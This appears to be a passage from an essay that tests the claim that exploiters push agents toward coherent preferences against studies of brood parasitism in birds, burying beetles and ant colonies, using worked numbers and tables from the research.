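The premise that exploiters seek out incoherent agents fits brood parasites less well. A cuckoo probably cannot tell before laying whether a particular warbler will reject its egg, and Asian koels laid even in dummy nests where no bird would incubate their eggs. But parasites that use undefended host species leave more young, so over generations selection can direct parasites towards hosts that accept their eggs.

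Parasites also evolve in ways that make a defence less valuable. In the last section's condition for when coherence is worth having, f × L > c, exploiters increase how often a flaw does harm (f) and how much the host loses each time (L), while what the host loses by avoiding the flaw (c) stays the same. But egg mimicry increases c, because a host that tries to reject well-matched eggs makes more mistakes with its own. Mimicry also reduces the share of L that the host can save.

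Suppose cuckoos lay in 10% of reed warbler nests. If the cuckoo's egg is easy to recognise and the warbler never makes a mistake, rejecting saves 2.5 eggs in each parasitised nest, an average gain of 0.25 eggs per nest. If the egg matches well, rejecting saves only 1.75 eggs in each parasitised nest and loses 0.4 in each of the others, an average loss of 0.19 eggs per nest. If the warbler made mistakes in only 10% of unparasitised nests, it would gain about 0.07 eggs per nest, still only roughly a quarter of the gain when the egg is easy to recognise. Better mimicry can therefore remove most of the selection for rejecting eggs, or reverse it, even if cuckoos are no more common.

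### Why some exploitation remains

The argument also requires the pressure to last until the flaw is gone. But in Takasu's models, rejection makes parasites rarer and stops spreading once parasitism falls to the critical rate.

With the reed warbler figures, that rate is about 19%. If cuckoos had laid in 40% of nests before any warbler rejected eggs, an average pair would have kept 2.4 of its four eggs. Rejection would then have spread until rejecters and acceptors each kept about 3.2 eggs, when selection would no longer favour it. By then the hosts would have recovered a little over half of their losses.

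How much exploitation remains depends on how often rejecters make mistakes. If they made them in 2% of unparasitised nests instead of 30%, parasitism would fall to about 1.4%, and nearly all the losses would disappear. The argument is therefore stronger when a defence rarely harms unexploited hosts. Even then, the population would stop changing because exploiters had become rare, and some hosts might still accept every egg.

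### Defences against one stage of parasitism

Hosts that have evolved defences against parasites usually have them at one or two stages of nesting. Reed warblers reject odd-looking eggs, but most of them feed the cuckoo chick. Superb fairy-wrens desert some cuckoo chicks but keep the eggs of their main parasite, and red wattlebirds attack koels but keep the koels' eggs.

*Agency and Coherence* suggests that small corrections add up. It opens with a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, in which someone trades five apples for something she later exchanges for two oranges, then trades the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. He argues that an optimising process that removes many such losses makes the parts of an agent consistent with each other, without any internal mechanism to check the whole.

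Defences against parasites need not add up in this way, because a host that already has one defence may gain nothing from a second, an effect called strategy-blocking. A defence can also work without improving recognition in general, as the Czech reed warblers' time limit on feeding does.

A bird that throws out a cuckoo's egg but feeds a cuckoo chick can be acting consistently if its goal is to raise its own young, because removing the egg can save a clutch, while removing the chick saves only time. The same behaviour seems inconsistent if the bird's goal is to keep foreign young out of its nest. Selection for more surviving young can produce hosts that reject eggs but accept chicks, so evidence that hosts defend themselves better is not evidence that they have become coherent about cuckoos in general.

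### Threats work on hosts that respond to them

In this argument, exploitation is a penalty for incoherence, but a parasite that retaliates can profit from a host that responds sensibly to incentives. In the models of Abou Chakra and colleagues, retaliation benefits the parasite only if the host gives in.

Suppose a host loses one chick by raising a cowbird and one by nesting again, and that rejecting an egg does no harm in itself. A host that rejects an egg, is attacked, and then accepts an egg in its replacement nest loses two chicks. If the parasite would attack the replacement nest too, a host that rejected again would lose another chick by building a third nest, and would still face the same threat. Accepting the egg is therefore at least as good for the host as rejecting again, and the parasite benefits.

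If every host rejected parasite eggs regardless of the consequences, retaliation would be pointless and might disappear. But an individual host that accepts an egg may still do better than one that rejects it, so selection may leave hosts vulnerable to the threat. A more coherent host could therefore be easier to exploit through retaliation.

The Illinois experiment supports only part of this reasoning. It shows that a warbler would have an incentive to accept a parasitic egg, but not whether any bird changes its behaviour in response to a threat.

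### Burying beetles that kill foreign larvae

Brood parasites also exploit animals other than birds. Burying beetles raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal and feed them partly digested meat. In the laboratory, females of the North American species *Nicrophorus pustulatus* can lay beside the broods of another North American species, *N. orbicollis*, and researchers suspect that they also do so in the wild. In *Divergent coevolutionary trajectories in parent–offspring interactions and discrimination against brood parasites*, Capodeanu-Nägler, Ruiz de la Torre and colleagues (2018) tested whether burying beetle species raise each other's larvae.

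Experimenters gave each pair of burying beetles a mouse carcass and 15 newly hatched larvae, either of the pair's own species or of another. They added the larvae only after the pair's own eggs had begun to hatch, because burying beetles kill larvae that arrive too early. The parents can follow this timing rule without recognising individual larvae, so a parasite's larvae could avoid being killed if they hatched at the right time.

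*N. orbicollis* parents raised more than half of the larvae of their own species, but none of the *N. pustulatus* larvae in 15 broods. In the other combinations, some foreign larvae survived, though fewer than larvae of the parents' own species. *N. pustulatus* and the German species *N. vespilloides* each raised some of the other's young. These two populations came from different continents, so neither had recently faced parasitism by the other.

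*N. pustulatus* larvae beg less than *N. orbicollis* larvae, so the parents might simply have received too weak a signal to start caring for them. The researchers tested this by changing the number and mixture of larvae:

| Larvae given to *N. orbicollis* parents | Broods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 *N. pustulatus* | 11 | No larvae survived |
| 8 of each species | 15 | A median of 4 *N. orbicollis* and 1 *N. pustulatus* survived |
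| 3 *N. orbicollis* and 13 *N. pustulatus* | 10 | No larvae survived in 6 broods; 1 *N. pustulatus* survived in the other 4 combined |

Doubling the number of *N. pustulatus* larvae did not help them, and parents with a mixed brood raised more of their own species. Capodeanu-Nägler and colleagues conclude that the parents probably recognise the foreign larvae, perhaps by smell, and eat them. They did not see parents eating larvae, but they found no dead larvae in the 30-larva broods.

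The results fit the claim that exploiters select for a defence. *N. orbicollis* rejects the larvae of *N. pustulatus*, which probably parasitises it, while beetles from separate continents accept each other's larvae. But the experiment included only one suspected pair of parasite and host, so some other difference between the species could explain the result. The experiment also does not show that the beetles became more consistent in general. *N. orbicollis* parents raised some *N. pustulatus* larvae when half the brood was their own species, and six of the ten broods with only three *N. orbicollis* larvae lost those as well. The losses could be a harmful side effect of the defence, or the parents may have stopped caring for the brood because too few acceptable larvae begged.

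### Ants that tolerate brood predators

Ants share their nests with many other animals, some of which eat the ants' eggs and larvae. *Do well-integrated species of an inquiline community have a lower brood predation* (Parmentier, Dekoninck and Wenseleers, 2016) covers 18 species that live with European red wood ants. If the ants had adjusted their defences to the harm each guest could do, they should have attacked egg-eating species most and kept them away from the brood.

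The researchers ran three experiments. To measure predation, they left a hungry guest with five ant eggs for a day. To measure aggression, they put a guest among 40 workers and counted how many of its first 20 encounters were hostile. To learn where the guests settled, they built nests of six connected chambers, added 360 workers with their brood, and recorded which guests were in the brood chamber three days after the ants moved in. If guests had spread out at random, about 17% of each species would have been there.

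| Guest | Individuals that ate ant eggs | Hostile encounters | Found in the brood chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clytra quadripunctata*, a leaf beetle larva | 67% | 1% | 45% |
| *Thiasophila angulata*, a rove beetle | 98% | 45% | 37% |
| *Quedius brevis*, a rove beetle | 93% | 82% | 0% |
| *Mastigusa arietina*, a spider | 10% | 73% | Ants killed all 15 |

Across the 17 species with both measurements, the ants were not significantly more hostile to species that ate more eggs (correlation 0.36), though with so few species the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Among the eight rove beetles the correlation was strong (0.88), so the ants do seem to respond to harm within one group of similar animals. But hostility did not always protect the brood. *Thiasophila* preferred the brood chamber despite frequent attacks, and 7 of 10 individuals still ate eggs with workers present.

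Among the ants' guests, small rove beetles can survive by slipping into cracks in the nest, while the *Clytra* larva withdraws into a protective case and blocks the opening with its armoured head. The ants may therefore be unable to detect or remove these animals, a problem that more consistent behaviour would not solve.

Parmentier and colleagues consider both the lag and the equilibrium explanations. Fighting takes workers away from other tasks, and rove beetles may release chemicals that disrupt the colony. Most of the guests eat ant brood only some of the time, and they also eat one another, which limits the harm. The experiments did not measure how many young a colony loses to its guests, so it is unclear how strongly selection favours a better defence.

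### What the evidence from birds cannot test

A supporter of the argument could reply that hosts have not had enough time to adapt. Biologists can test this by following new hosts, such as red wattlebirds, and by comparing old hosts with new ones. A new host's rules may also be weak evidence about coherence. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer point out that several rules may do equally well in the environment where they evolved, and that some may do very badly in a new one. A parasite's arrival can create such a new environment. But more time would not change the behaviour of a host for which accepting is the best response.

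Birds also have few chances to learn from being parasitised. A reed warbler that nests once a season for two seasons, at 6% parasitism, has about a one in 280 chance of finding a cuckoo's egg in both nests, so it would rarely get to use even a perfect lesson from the first. An agent that met exploiters every day would have far more opportunities. Great reed warblers in Hungary are a better test than British reed warblers because more than 40% of their nests contain a cuckoo's egg. Researchers could follow marked birds there to see whether those that have raised a cuckoo reject more eggs or chicks the next year.

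A money pump can drain the same agent repeatedly, whereas a cuckoo usually takes one brood and may never meet that host again. Repeated losses should give a much stronger incentive to change. Cowbirds that destroy a nest and lay in its replacement are closer to a money pump, as are predators that live inside an ant colony for long periods. But neither is known to profit from inconsistent preferences, so these cases cannot show how quickly an agent would correct a preference cycle that repeatedly lost it something it valued.

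An agent that can reason might also learn more from one loss than a bird does. After rejecting a white egg, some grey bushchats rejected a blue one that they would normally have kept, so birds can extend a lesson from one kind of egg to another. An agent that understood why the egg was a threat could apply the lesson to the parasite's chick, and perhaps to other kinds of exploitation. Even then, it might only learn to avoid the exploiter, without becoming coherent. Experiments on hosts cannot settle this, because they do not show that any host reasons in this way.

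Researchers could look for inconsistent preferences in hosts more directly by offering parents three kinds of chick, two at a time, and recording which kind gets more food in each pair. If the parents preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, researchers could then test whether any parasite benefits from this cycle, and whether hosts that have lived with that parasite for longer are less likely to have such a cycle.
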